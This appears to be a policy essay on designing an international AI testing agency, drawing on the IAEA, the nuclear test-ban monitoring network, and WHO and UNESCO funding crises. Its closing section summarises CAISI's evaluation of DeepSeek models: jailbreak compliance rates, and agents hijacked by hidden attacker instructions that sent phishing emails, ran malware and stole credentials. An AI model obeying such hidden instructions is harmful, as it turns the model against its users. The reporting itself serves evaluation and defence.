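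The host state could also block an unwelcome conclusion by calling it classified. To prevent this, the agency and the host could agree on a short list of statements before the test and clear all of them for release. One might be that the model gave real help with a step experts consider difficult, another that it gave none, and a third that the staff could not complete the test as agreed. The staff would then pick the true one without needing further permission. If no statement appeared by an agreed date, the agency would announce that.

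Britain and the US could try this first, since AISI and CAISI have already tested unreleased models together. The announcement of CAISI's May agreements mentions evaluators from across the American government but no foreign ones, so the developer would probably also have to consent.

### Testing without seeing the other side's secrets

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data the user isn't allowed to see. They plan to study how to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

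According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will use PySyft, OpenMined's main program, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy. The data stays on its owner's server. A researcher writes an analysis program, usually testing it on invented data in the same format, and sends it to the owner. The owner checks that the program won't leak anything, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

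The agency could use this method to check transcripts that it may not read. The transcripts would stay in London or Washington, and the agency would send a program to count the attempts, recalculate the score and look for machine faults. The agency would have to trust that the institute ran the program on the real, complete transcripts. To make cheating harder, the institute could give the agency a digital fingerprint of the files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) on the day of the test. This would expose later changes, but not attempts that the institute had left out from the start.

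A test is more difficult if the developer won't reveal the model and the institute won't reveal the questions. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
2. Each sends its secret to the enclave in encrypted form.
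3. The enclave produces a signed record of the program it is running, which both sides check.
4. Both release their keys, and the model answers the questions inside the enclave.
5. Only the score comes out.

Even a score can leak secrets if people run the test often enough. Someone who ran it with 100 questions and then with only 99 of them could work out how the model did on the one left out, so the parties would have to limit the number of runs. They would also have to trust the chip's maker, and the agency would need a way to confirm that the developer had supplied the same model it planned to release. A computer would have to do the marking, which is a drawback for weapons questions, where a small error can make an answer useless. A test like The Last Ones would be even harder to run, because the whole simulated network would have to run where the developer couldn't see it.

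CAISI and OpenMined have announced research, and a working service for classified tests may be a long way off. One use they mention is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, a much less sensitive subject than weapons. NIST has already launched a programme for the easier case in which only the test data is hidden. Developers can have models assessed in a closed environment on data they have not seen, initially for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). An AI agency could start with a similar trial, using harmless questions and an open model, to find out whether its members would believe the result.

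### How the IAEA handles intelligence from its members

An agency that accepts secret findings may eventually have to accuse someone based on them. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faced this problem with Iran. From 2005 it examined more than a thousand pages of documents from a member state that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear weapon.

In its November 2011 report, the IAEA explained how it had tested this material. Its staff asked the state that supplied the documents what forensic work it had done and what its sources were. They compared the contents with information from more than ten other member states, their own investigations and what Iran had told them. They also checked whether the technical details, names and dates were consistent, and judged the information credible overall.

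Iran replied that the documents were forgeries. It also complained that the IAEA had shown it much of the material only in electronic form and had not handed over the originals. This was partly beyond the IAEA's control, because it did not always have permission to give Iran copies.

The IAEA could check the documents because it had other sources and its own inspectors. If CAISI sent an AI agency a single classified result, the agency would have nothing to compare it with unless it ran a test itself or asked another institute to run one. It could at least try an unclassified test of a related skill. For example, if CAISI reported that a model was dangerously good at helping with pathogens, the agency could test whether the model was also unusually good at solving ordinary laboratory problems. A poor score wouldn't disprove the finding, but it would be a reason to question CAISI further.

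A developer could answer an accusation more easily than Iran could, because it has the model and can repeat the test if it knows what the test was. The agency should therefore publish a finding against a named company only if the supplying state lets someone at the company see enough of the evidence to respond. If the state refuses, the agency could still warn its members privately and tell them that the developer hasn't had a chance to reply.

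An American company may well have employees with the clearance to see classified weapons questions, but the US government would be very unlikely to show those questions to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. To publish findings about Chinese models, the agency would have to rely on tests it could show to the developer. Open-weight models like Kimi K3 offer a good opportunity to do this.

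## Keeping data flowing from facilities a host state controls

A host state that has agreed to share its test results can still stop sending them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has faced this risk for nearly 30 years. It monitors for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of detectors that its member states own and run. Most of the data arrive, even from states that have not ratified the treaty, but Russian and Chinese stations have stopped transmitting at awkward moments.

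The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026). The treaty will take effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the US. Until then the CTBTO is formally a preparatory commission, though it already operates the network.

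### Who owns, runs and pays for the stations

The network, called the International Monitoring System, will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when it is complete. These will be 16 laboratories and 321 stations of four kinds. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

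The host state owns and operates each station but has to follow the CTBTO's rules. The two sides are supposed to settle the details in a facility agreement. As the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* explains, the host promises to test, run and maintain the station, supply its utilities and transmit its data to Vienna. The agreement also covers visits by CTBTO technicians, physical security, fault reporting and help with imports. Customs clearance matters because a spare part held at a border can keep a station from operating, and the CTBTO made 350 deliveries to 63 host countries in 2025.

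By 2026, only 42 of the 89 host states had a facility agreement in force. Russia's took effect in December 2006. The US and China have never signed one, although stations in both countries send data.

The CTBTO supports most certified stations through contracts with their operators. The exceptions are the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the main seismic network. Their hosts pay for upkeep, while the CTBTO pays to authenticate and transmit the data, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Some developing countries have struggled with the upkeep, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped them. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025. If an AI agency left all running costs to the hosts, the institutes with the smallest budgets would probably have similar gaps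 in operation.

### How the data travel, and what protects them

Readings travel to a data centre in Vienna by satellite, mobile network, internet or cable, mostly in near real time. The centre analyses them and gives all signatories both the analysis and the raw data. Within hours of a suspected explosion, every signatory should know its time, place, depth and magnitude. The CTBTO leaves governments to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Because they have the raw data, they can repeat the analysis and don't have to trust the centre's.

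Eight states manage part of this communication network themselves. Data from two of China's main seismic stations, for example, pass through the national data centre in Beijing, according to the CTBTO. A relay like this gives the host a chance to change or delay the data.

Digital signatures deal with the first danger. Equipment at the station uses a secret key to attach a code to each block of data, and the centre in Vienna checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes the data on the way, the check fails. Stations also have sensors that can report an opened vault door or equipment housing, which makes it harder to feed in a false signal before the equipment signs it. But signatures can't stop a host from withholding the data altogether.

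Certification and uptime targets are meant to keep the equipment reliable. The CTBTO certifies a station once it meets the technical and operating requirements, and reviews it again after any major change. During training, the CTBTO told Chinese station managers that a certified station should deliver 98% of its data. Many stations fall short of that. In 2024 the infrasound network averaged 97.5%, radionuclide stations that collect particles 95.5%, the main seismic network 87.8%, and the auxiliary seismic and hydroacoustic networks about 84%.

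Most gaps in the data have ordinary causes. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for monitoring stations that had failed or were likely to fail, in countries including New Zealand, Japan, Canada, China and Russia. An AI agency would need a similar record of routine delays and breakdowns before it could reasonably treat a missing result as a refusal.

Overlapping coverage is the best protection the test-ban treaty's monitoring network has against a host that sends no data. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in other countries can detect an explosion the host wants to hide. The network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although the country hosts no stations and has not signed the treaty.

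Small explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 the US accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a seismic station in neighbouring Kazakhstan recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. According to a CTBTO statement (2026), the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that, so the data alone could not show what caused them.

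### The Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Russian officials said it happened during a rocket test involving "isotope power sources". Outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the CTBTO announced that four international stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, as The Barents Observer reported.

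That same day, the two radionuclide stations nearest the site stopped transmitting. More stopped later, and DW named five in all. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that Russia had seven such stations.

| Station | Region | Stopped transmitting | Position on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | European Russia | 10 August | No return announced |
| Kirov | European Russia | 10 August | No return announced |
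| Zalesovo | Altai, southern Siberia | 13 August | No return announced |
| Bilibino | Far east | 13 August | Working again |
| Peleduy | Eastern Siberia | Date not given | Working again |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that Dubna and Kirov had "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about (Reuters, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*, 2019). But the timing looked suspicious. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation in which a plume from the explosion reached the two stations on 10 and 11 August. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion system. He called this "not a legitimate reason" to cut off the data (The Moscow Times, 2019).

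Deliberate interference seems more likely than not to have caused the outages, but the CTBTO had no way to prove it. If each of the seven stations had independently been out of action 4.5% of the time, the average for such stations in 2024, the chance of finding four or more out at any given moment would have been about 1 in 8,000. But a fault in a shared communication link could have stopped several at once, and the Russian explanation implied something similar. The outage at Bilibino is also hard to explain as an attempt to hide the plume, because the station lay outside the area covered by Zerbo's simulation.

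Overlapping coverage preserved only part of the evidence. The four stations could confirm an explosion, but the silent ones would have measured the radioactivity. According to DW, the modelled cloud would have travelled almost entirely over Russian territory, so foreign radionuclide stations could not easily replace the silent ones. Evidence about the cause had to come from elsewhere, and by 26 August a log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) cited fission isotopes that indicated a reactor accident.

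Because the network's stations are designed to transmit all the time, outsiders knew within days which had stopped and when. Peleduy and Bilibino had stored their readings and began sending the missing data once they were working again.

The stations stopped transmitting even though Russia had by then ratified the treaty and its facility agreement had been in force for more than 12 years. The network exists to detect nuclear weapon tests, and the accident was not one, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) points out. If Russia did switch the stations off, it interrupted test-ban data to protect a secret other than a nuclear test. An AI agency could face the same problem if the logs of a routine cyber test happened to reveal a weakness that the host's intelligence service was using.

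### The Chinese stations

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory. Until 2013 none of the stations had a connection to the treaty's organisation (CTBTO) in Vienna. Lassina Zerbo visited China that August, days after becoming head of the CTBTO, and the organisation trained the station managers in September. Data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). The CTBTO certified the first station in December 2016 and four more in 2017.

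In 2018 all five stopped transmitting, and they didn't resume until August 2019. The Trump administration later accused China of "blocking the flow of data". But a CTBTO spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US concerned China may be secretly conducting nuclear tests*, said the certification work had ended and the organisation was still negotiating contracts with the Chinese operators for the period after it. Transmission resumed when they reached agreement. The American report acknowledged that there were "more plausible explanations" than a hidden test, according to The Washington Times (2020).

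The spokeswoman's account fits the dates, but China could still have dragged out the negotiations. An AI agency could avoid this kind of doubt by signing the operating contract before it qualifies a laboratory. Then nobody could blame an unsigned contract if the laboratory stopped sending results.

China's part of the network is still incomplete in 2026. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists six certified stations, four auxiliary seismic stations that China has installed but the CTBTO has not certified, one infrasound station under construction and a planned laboratory. The CTBTO certified the sixth station, an infrasound station at Kunming, in 2025, although it had expected China to install that station in 2014. China still has no facility agreement.

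### Operating before the treaty is in force

Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* notes that states send their data voluntarily while the treaty is not in force. A facility agreement adds a formal commitment, but the Russian case shows that the CTBTO can do little if a host breaks it.

The organisation also can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. According to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), about 250 experts met in Namibia in November 2026 to practise such an inspection by looking for signs of an imaginary explosion, in only the third exercise of its kind. Inspectors might be able to find out more about the events of June 2020 if they could visit the site.

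Governments even disagree about how to use the data before the treaty takes effect. In March 2026 Russia's mission in Vienna argued that monitoring data are not meant for drawing conclusions until then (Gazeta.Ru, *В постпредстве РФ заявили о рисках для архитектуры ядерного нераспространения из-за США*, 2026). If an AI agency began work under a temporary arrangement, a government that disliked a result could make the same argument. The founders should therefore state in the first agreement that members may rely on the agency's findings from the start.

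Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, but it still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna, according to an interview with Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's current head, in Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). One likely reason is that signatories receive data from everyone else's stations, including their rivals', and can use the network for more than checking compliance. By 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use it for tsunami warnings.

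An AI agency could likewise start collecting results before any member ratified its treaty, and could reward hosts with other institutes' findings and early warnings about cyber weaknesses. But it should not copy the rule on entry into force. If the treaty needed ratification by every state with a leading AI developer, the US and China would each have a veto, and the agency could go without inspection powers for decades.

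### What would work for AI testing

The most useful practice to borrow is the continuous flow of signed data. Suppose AISI agrees to run ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, on the agency's behalf. The agency registers the test in advance, and AISI's machines automatically sign and send each log. If the British government stops the test after six attempts, the agency has six logs and knows when the seventh failed to arrive. If the agency had agreed to wait for a final report, it might spend weeks unsure whether the test had been stopped or the report was just late.

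The CTBTO's practice of sending all its data to every member would not suit logs that contain working attacks. The agency could keep those logs to itself and tell members only whether each test had started, finished or stopped early. For classified tests, the institute could send the agency only each log's digital fingerprint.

Late data are also less useful in AI testing than in radiation monitoring. A week-old radiation reading can still show what happened, but a developer may release its model before the missing logs arrive. The agency's agreement with each host state should set a deadline for delivering data. If data are still missing after the deadline, the agency should announce that it has no complete result.

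The agency would learn little about the quality of the testing from signatures and uptime figures. Unlike a seismometer, which records whatever shakes it, a tester has to choose how thoroughly to probe a model. An institute could deliver a complete set of validly signed logs from a weak test, such as one that allowed 5 million tokens per attempt when the agency had asked for 100 million. The agency would still have to check the settings and the model version itself.

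Overlapping coverage is the protection that an AI agency would find hardest to reproduce. Kazakhstan's station can record a tremor in China without China's cooperation, but an unreleased model on a company's servers emits no signal that others can detect. A second institute cannot test the model unless it is given access. There are also far fewer testing institutes than monitoring stations. The CTBTO lost two of a planned 80 radionuclide stations when Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting. An AI agency that lost AISI would lose the larger of the two teams with the most experience of unreleased models.

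Once the model is on sale, institutes in Singapore, Australia or Japan could run the same test on the public version and compare their results with the host's. The public version would usually have stronger safeguards, so a lower score wouldn't prove much. But if the institutes found a dangerous ability that the host had failed to report, the agency would have good reason to ask for the original logs. A host that expected such a check within a month of every release would take a bigger risk by sending a misleading result.

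## Paying for the work when members can leave

A government that stops cooperating with an agency can withdraw money and staff as well as data. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the US to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, which got about 18% of its funding from the US. The US was due to remain a member for another year, but TVC News reported that three days after the order the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told staff that the WHO planned to halt recruitment.

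An AI agency could be more exposed, because it would probably rely on the same few states for cash, testers and computers.

### What members can give

The agency's most predictable income is the assessed contribution, the sum each member state must pay. WHO's *Assessed contributions* explains that the UN sets the scale for these payments mainly by GDP. No WHO member pays more than 22% of the total. The agency can spend these dues on anything in the budget its members have approved, so a large payer has little say over individual projects. But it can put pressure on the whole agency by paying late. An agency that hasn't received its dues can't safely offer three-year contracts, so it tends to stop hiring.

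Voluntary contributions come on top of the dues. WHO calls a voluntary contribution "core" if it can spend the money freely and "thematic" if the donor attaches only minimal conditions. Donors can also earmark a contribution, which restricts it to a stated purpose such as testing models for cyber risks. Earmarking lets a donor shape the agency's programme without winning a vote, because the agency will do the work that somebody has paid for.

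Members can also give in kind, by lending staff, laboratory time or equipment. Pooled testing would rely mostly on such contributions, which the agency couldn't redirect to other work. If AISI lent ten cyber specialists, the agency couldn't use them to grade a model's answers in Kiswahili, and the British government could recall them. The US often lent officials to work in the WHO's offices until it recalled them in 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025).

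### The WHO's dependence on earmarked money

Dues fell from 25% of the WHO's budget in 2010–11 to 12% in 2020–21 (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, *Flexibly funding WHO*, 2023; also in Health Policy Watch, *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations*). In 2025 voluntary contributions made up 83% of the WHO's revenue of $3.1 billion. Think Global Health reports that only 8% of the voluntary money for its programme budget was flexible or thematic, so the WHO could do little for neglected areas such as non-communicable diseases.

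In 2022 the members agreed in principle to reduce this dependence. They raised dues by 20% for 2024–25 and by another 20% for 2026–27, and want dues to cover half the budget by 2030. Tedros told the WHO's executive board in February 2026 that he wanted an organisation "that's no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

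The US left before this reform had got very far. It had supplied less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, but 34% of the money for health emergencies, about half for tuberculosis and 75% for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. An AI agency should therefore track each donor's share of each programme, because a state that gave 10% of the agency's cash could still be paying for nearly all of its work on biological weapons.

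The American decision left the WHO about $600 million short through the end of 2025. The WHO cut its main budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and planned to reduce its departments from 76 to 34, according to The Star's *World Health Organization scales back work after funding cuts* (2025). It expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 in June 2026.

When the US joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues in full for that financial year. It gave the notice, but RNZ (2026) reports that it still owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025 when the year ended in January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) confirms that the US government stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its personnel during the notice year. The WHO has questioned whether a state can leave without settling its debts,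 but it has no obvious way to make the US pay.

Other members did not quickly fill the gap. Britain and Germany were reducing their own spending on global health, and Argentina announced that it would leave too, according to Bloomberg Government's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints (Correct)* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later there was no record of any payment, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). That report comes from a Taiwanese outlet, which may be more skeptical than most of Chinese promises. Still, an agency in the WHO's position would be wise not to hire staff until the promised money arrives.

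### What happened to the influenza laboratories

The WHO also relied on the US for laboratory work. Its influenza network collects samples from patients in over 130 countries and sends them to seven larger laboratories, called collaborating centres, which help choose vaccine strains, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The WHO lists these centres in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. The US has two, including one in Atlanta at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC is also a reference laboratory for H5 viruses, which include dangerous kinds of bird flu, according to Public Citizen.

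A former CDC official told Michigan Public (2025) that after Trump's order, the CDC received 427 samples from February to July 2025, 60% fewer than in the same months of 2024. The number of countries sending samples fell by 65%, to 12. The CDC did not respond to questions about these figures. Some countries may have sent their samples to another centre instead, so the network as a whole may have lost much less than the CDC did.

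The network kept working after the US left the WHO in January 2026. CDC scientists took part remotely in the February meeting that chose flu vaccine strains for the next northern winter, and the WHO issued its recommendations as usual, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall flu shots*. A year earlier, CIDRAP had reported that the WHO didn't know whether the Americans would attend.

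The US needs flu vaccines that match strains arriving from abroad, so it had a good reason to keep its scientists involved. An AI agency should allow an institute to keep testing and exchanging results after its government leaves. CAISI, for example, might stay to get early findings on Chinese models. If an institute did leave, the agency couldn't simply send the institute's work to another laboratory, as the WHO can with flu samples.

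### UNESCO's sudden loss in 2011

A state can also stop paying without leaving. On 31 October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The US cut off its contributions the same day, PBS reported, because US laws from the 1990s prohibit funding for UN agencies that admit members without full statehood. The US had provided 22% of UNESCO's budget, about $80 million a year. It remained a member and continued to attend meetings and vote.

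The US usually paid at the end of the year, by which time UNESCO had already spent or allocated the money. Irina Bokova, then UNESCO's director-general, put the missing dues at $72 million, according to Global Policy Forum. UN News' *UNESCO sets up fund to cover budget shortfall* gives a lower figure of $65 million for the 2011 shortfall, and a Swissinfo report gives $35 million. UNESCO immediately used its working capital fund of $31 million. It also froze hiring and existing programmes, cancelled planned programmes, renegotiated contracts and cut back on translation and outside consultants.

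An AI agency inside the UN system might trigger the same laws if it admitted Palestine, even if the US president wanted to keep paying. The founders could probably avoid this by creating the agency outside the UN, but it would then lose some of the legitimacy that a UN body has with countries that have no institute. Being part of the UN also wouldn't guarantee American support, since the Trump administration has begun to withdraw from UNESCO.

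### Does earmarking change what agencies do?

Critics of earmarking argue that it lets donors set an agency's priorities. *One step forward, one step sideways* reports that WHO spending in Africa and the Western Pacific favoured infectious diseases far beyond their share of illness and death. The imbalance was greater in donor-directed money than in the regular budget. This fits the critics' argument, but the regular budget was skewed too, so earmarking can't be the whole explanation.

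*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) covers 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Evaluators had rated the organisation's performance on each project, and the researchers converted the ratings to a common scale from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored about 0.06 points lower than projects paid for entirely from core funds, after adjusting for differences between countries, sectors and years.

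This gap is tiny. For individual organisations, it was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and there was no clear difference in whether projects achieved their objectives. The extra cost looks more serious. Among about 3,100 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise, which the researchers attribute to donors' extra reporting requirements and other demands.

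Donors might simply have chosen projects that were harder to run. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how often each type of loan attracted earmarked money. This method increased the estimated ratings gap to almost half a point, but it also implied that earmarking made supervision about 20 times as expensive. That is hard to believe, so the simpler estimates are probably a better guide.

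Ihl, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that core money seems to produce better results. But only six of the studies measured results, and those six covered development projects, which are quite unlike testing a model. Ege and Bauer's findings about staff may apply better to an AI agency. They studied 15 UN agencies from 2002 to 2015 and found that earmarked money led to more staff, but that agencies relying on it more had a smaller share of their staff on permanent contracts. An AI agency that could offer only short contracts would struggle to keep specialists whom developers also want to hire.

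Earmarking has a reasonable defence, though. Core funding for development organisations stayed fairly stable from 1990 to 2020, while earmarked funding rose from almost nothing to about half of the total, so Heinzel and colleagues think earmarked money mostly added to core money instead of replacing it. Governments also have to show their parliaments what a payment achieved, which is much easier when they paid for a particular project. Ihl and colleagues note that earmarking can also push an agency to take up work within its mandate that it would otherwise neglect.

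An AI agency should therefore probably accept earmarked money, but it should set the terms. If Singapore offered to pay for more tests in South-East Asian languages, the agency would gain a programme that its largest members might never have funded. It should charge Singapore the programme's full cost, since UN agencies often subsidise earmarked projects from core funds. It should also refuse any condition about which company to test or when to publish. The same rules should apply to developers that offer free use of their models.

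### A worked example

Suppose an AI agency spends $100 million and uses 20,000 hours of testing each year. One state pays it $12 million in dues and another $10 million earmarked for cyber tests. That state's institute also supplies 10,000 of the testing hours in kind. Other institutes and the agency's staff supply the rest. The agency has $10 million in reserve.

On 1 January the state gives a year's notice. Like the US in 2025, it stops paying and recalls its people straight away.

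| When | Money | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The agency loses $1.8 million a month and freezes hiring | The state's institute stops work, leaving some tests unfinished, and its lent staff go home |
| After five and a half months | The reserve runs out, unless the agency has already made cuts | The agency starts to let its own cyber testers go |
| After a year | The state's membership ends, and the agency has to plan for $22 million less every year | Some tests have become too easy for new models, and fewer people are left to replace them |
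| Not at all | The other members' $78 million, if they keep paying | The other 10,000 hours, and any tests, logs and standards that the agency owns |

The agency could replace the lost money more easily than the lost testers. The remaining members would have to pay 28% more to replace the money, but they would have to double their testing hours. Extra money wouldn't buy those hours quickly, because experienced testers are scarce and most already work for a government or a developer.

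The agency would then have to choose between testing fewer models and checking each one less carefully. If a test takes 500 hours and two institutes test every model separately, 20,000 hours a year are enough for 20 models. With 10,000 hours, the agency could test ten models this way, or all 20 with one institute per model.

Losing the earmarked $10 million would hurt some programmes more than others. If it had paid for three-quarters of the cyber programme, as American money did for the WHO's HIV programme, the cyber testers would lose most of their budget while colleagues writing standards would lose very little. The agency could move some of its dues to cyber testing, but not money other donors had earmarked for something else.

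If the departing state was also home to the leading developers, the agency might lose its access to unreleased models at the same time, and the other members could not restore that access by contributing more money.

### Which safeguards would help

A notice period gives an agency time to plan, but the WHO's experience suggests that it doesn't secure money or staff. To help with the money, the agency could require each member to deposit an extra year's dues on joining, and keep the deposit if the member left without paying what it owed. In the example, the deposit would cover the missing $12 million in dues for the notice year, but not the earmarked $10 million. The agency could also require a departing state's institute to finish any test it had started. A government that left in anger might ignore this requirement, but its institute would have a reason to comply if it wanted to keep working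 with the others.

Reserves are available immediately and don't depend on the departing state's goodwill. UNESCO's $31 million covered less than half of the shortfall Bokova described. The agency in the example would need $22 million to get through a full year without its largest contributor. Saving that much would take more than seven years at 3% of its budget a year, so the founders would do better to pay for the reserve at the start. The agency should spend part of it in advance on standby contracts with private evaluators and universities, because it could not find testers with cash alone in the week an institute withdrew.

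The agency should also collect dues before the year begins and commit only money it has received. This would have reduced the shock at UNESCO. A rule alone won't make every member pay on time. Apart from the US, 46 WHO members failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year. The agency could withhold detailed findings from members that are behind on their dues but still send them urgent warnings.

A cap on each state's share needs to cover more than dues. The WHO's 22% limit on dues didn't stop the US from paying for three-quarters of the HIV programme. But a strict cap on testing hours would reduce the amount of testing. If no state could supply more than a third of the hours, the state in the example could give only 5,000 alongside the others' 10,000. The agency would immediately lose a quarter of its testing to avoid losing half if that state left.

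The agency would do better to accept all the hours and limit what it uses them for. The largest institute could supply up to a third of the hours for pre-release tests, which members rely on most. Its remaining hours could go to work that the agency could pause without much harm, such as trying out new tests on open-weight models. The cap would restrict the largest institute less as other institutes grew.

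Multi-year pledges would help the agency offer longer contracts. The WHO's first pledging round sought $7 billion for 2025–28, and KFF reports that it had brought in $3.8 billion in pledges. A later government can break a pledge, so the agency should insist on signed agreements with payment dates and stagger the agreements so that no more than about a quarter of its income is up for renewal in any year. Institutes could also pledge testing time, each promising a fixed number of weeks a year for three years.

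Raising the share of dues, as the WHO is doing, would give the agency more freedom in how it spends its money. Higher dues offer less protection when a member leaves, since the US stopped paying its dues along with its other contributions. If the founders can't get every safeguard, they should first secure testing hours from a second large institute, even if they have to help pay for them. In the example, an agency with a full reserve but no second institute could pay its staff for another year but couldn't properly test half of its models.

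## When an institute tests its own country's firms

An institute can have enough money, staff and access and still mislead the agency, because its government has an interest in the result. Most leading developers are American, so CAISI often tests models from companies that its own department is supposed to help. AISI mostly tests foreign companies' models, but it needs those companies' goodwill to get the models.

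### How bias could enter

An institute might be lenient towards domestic firms. It could allow a model too few attempts, stop looking after finding one flaw, or call a worrying result inconclusive. The best evidence of leniency would be a worse result from a second institute that ran the same test on the same model. Another sign would be outsiders repeatedly finding flaws after release that the home institute should have caught.

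An institute could be unfairly harsh on foreign rivals of its country's firms by running their models at poor settings, picking unflattering comparisons, or describing ordinary weaknesses as threats. If a foreign model has open weights, outsiders can check for this fairly easily by repeating the test. They can also compare the report's wording with its figures.

Selective publication is harder to detect because every published result may be accurate. Suppose an institute tests ten domestic and ten foreign models, finds serious weaknesses in five of each, and publishes only the results for the five foreign models. Nobody could discover this from the published reports without a list of every test the institute had run.

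It isn't always obvious which result a government would prefer. If an American model is very good at hacking, officials in Washington might present this as proof of a technical lead, or worry that it will invite regulation. The agency therefore has to ask what the host state would gain from a high or low score.

### What the US government asks of CAISI

CAISI is the American industry's main point of contact in government. Its agreements with developers are meant to support "voluntary product improvements" as well as testing and, according to NIST, to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI. A developer may trust a tester more easily if the tester also helps it, but helping gives the tester a relationship to protect.

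The only evaluations the administration's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish are those of frontier models from China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI also has to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and possible foreign influence through it.

Some members of Congress worry that the Commerce Department's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. Transformer reports that they have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or State. Others like the competitive side of the centre's work. When Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, he praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

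### The first DeepSeek report

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

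The gaps in security were much larger. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to be "hijacked", meaning they followed an attacker's hidden instructions instead of the user's. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

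CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The underlying rates are less alarming than that ratio. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives about 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models, and 2 to 3% for the American models.

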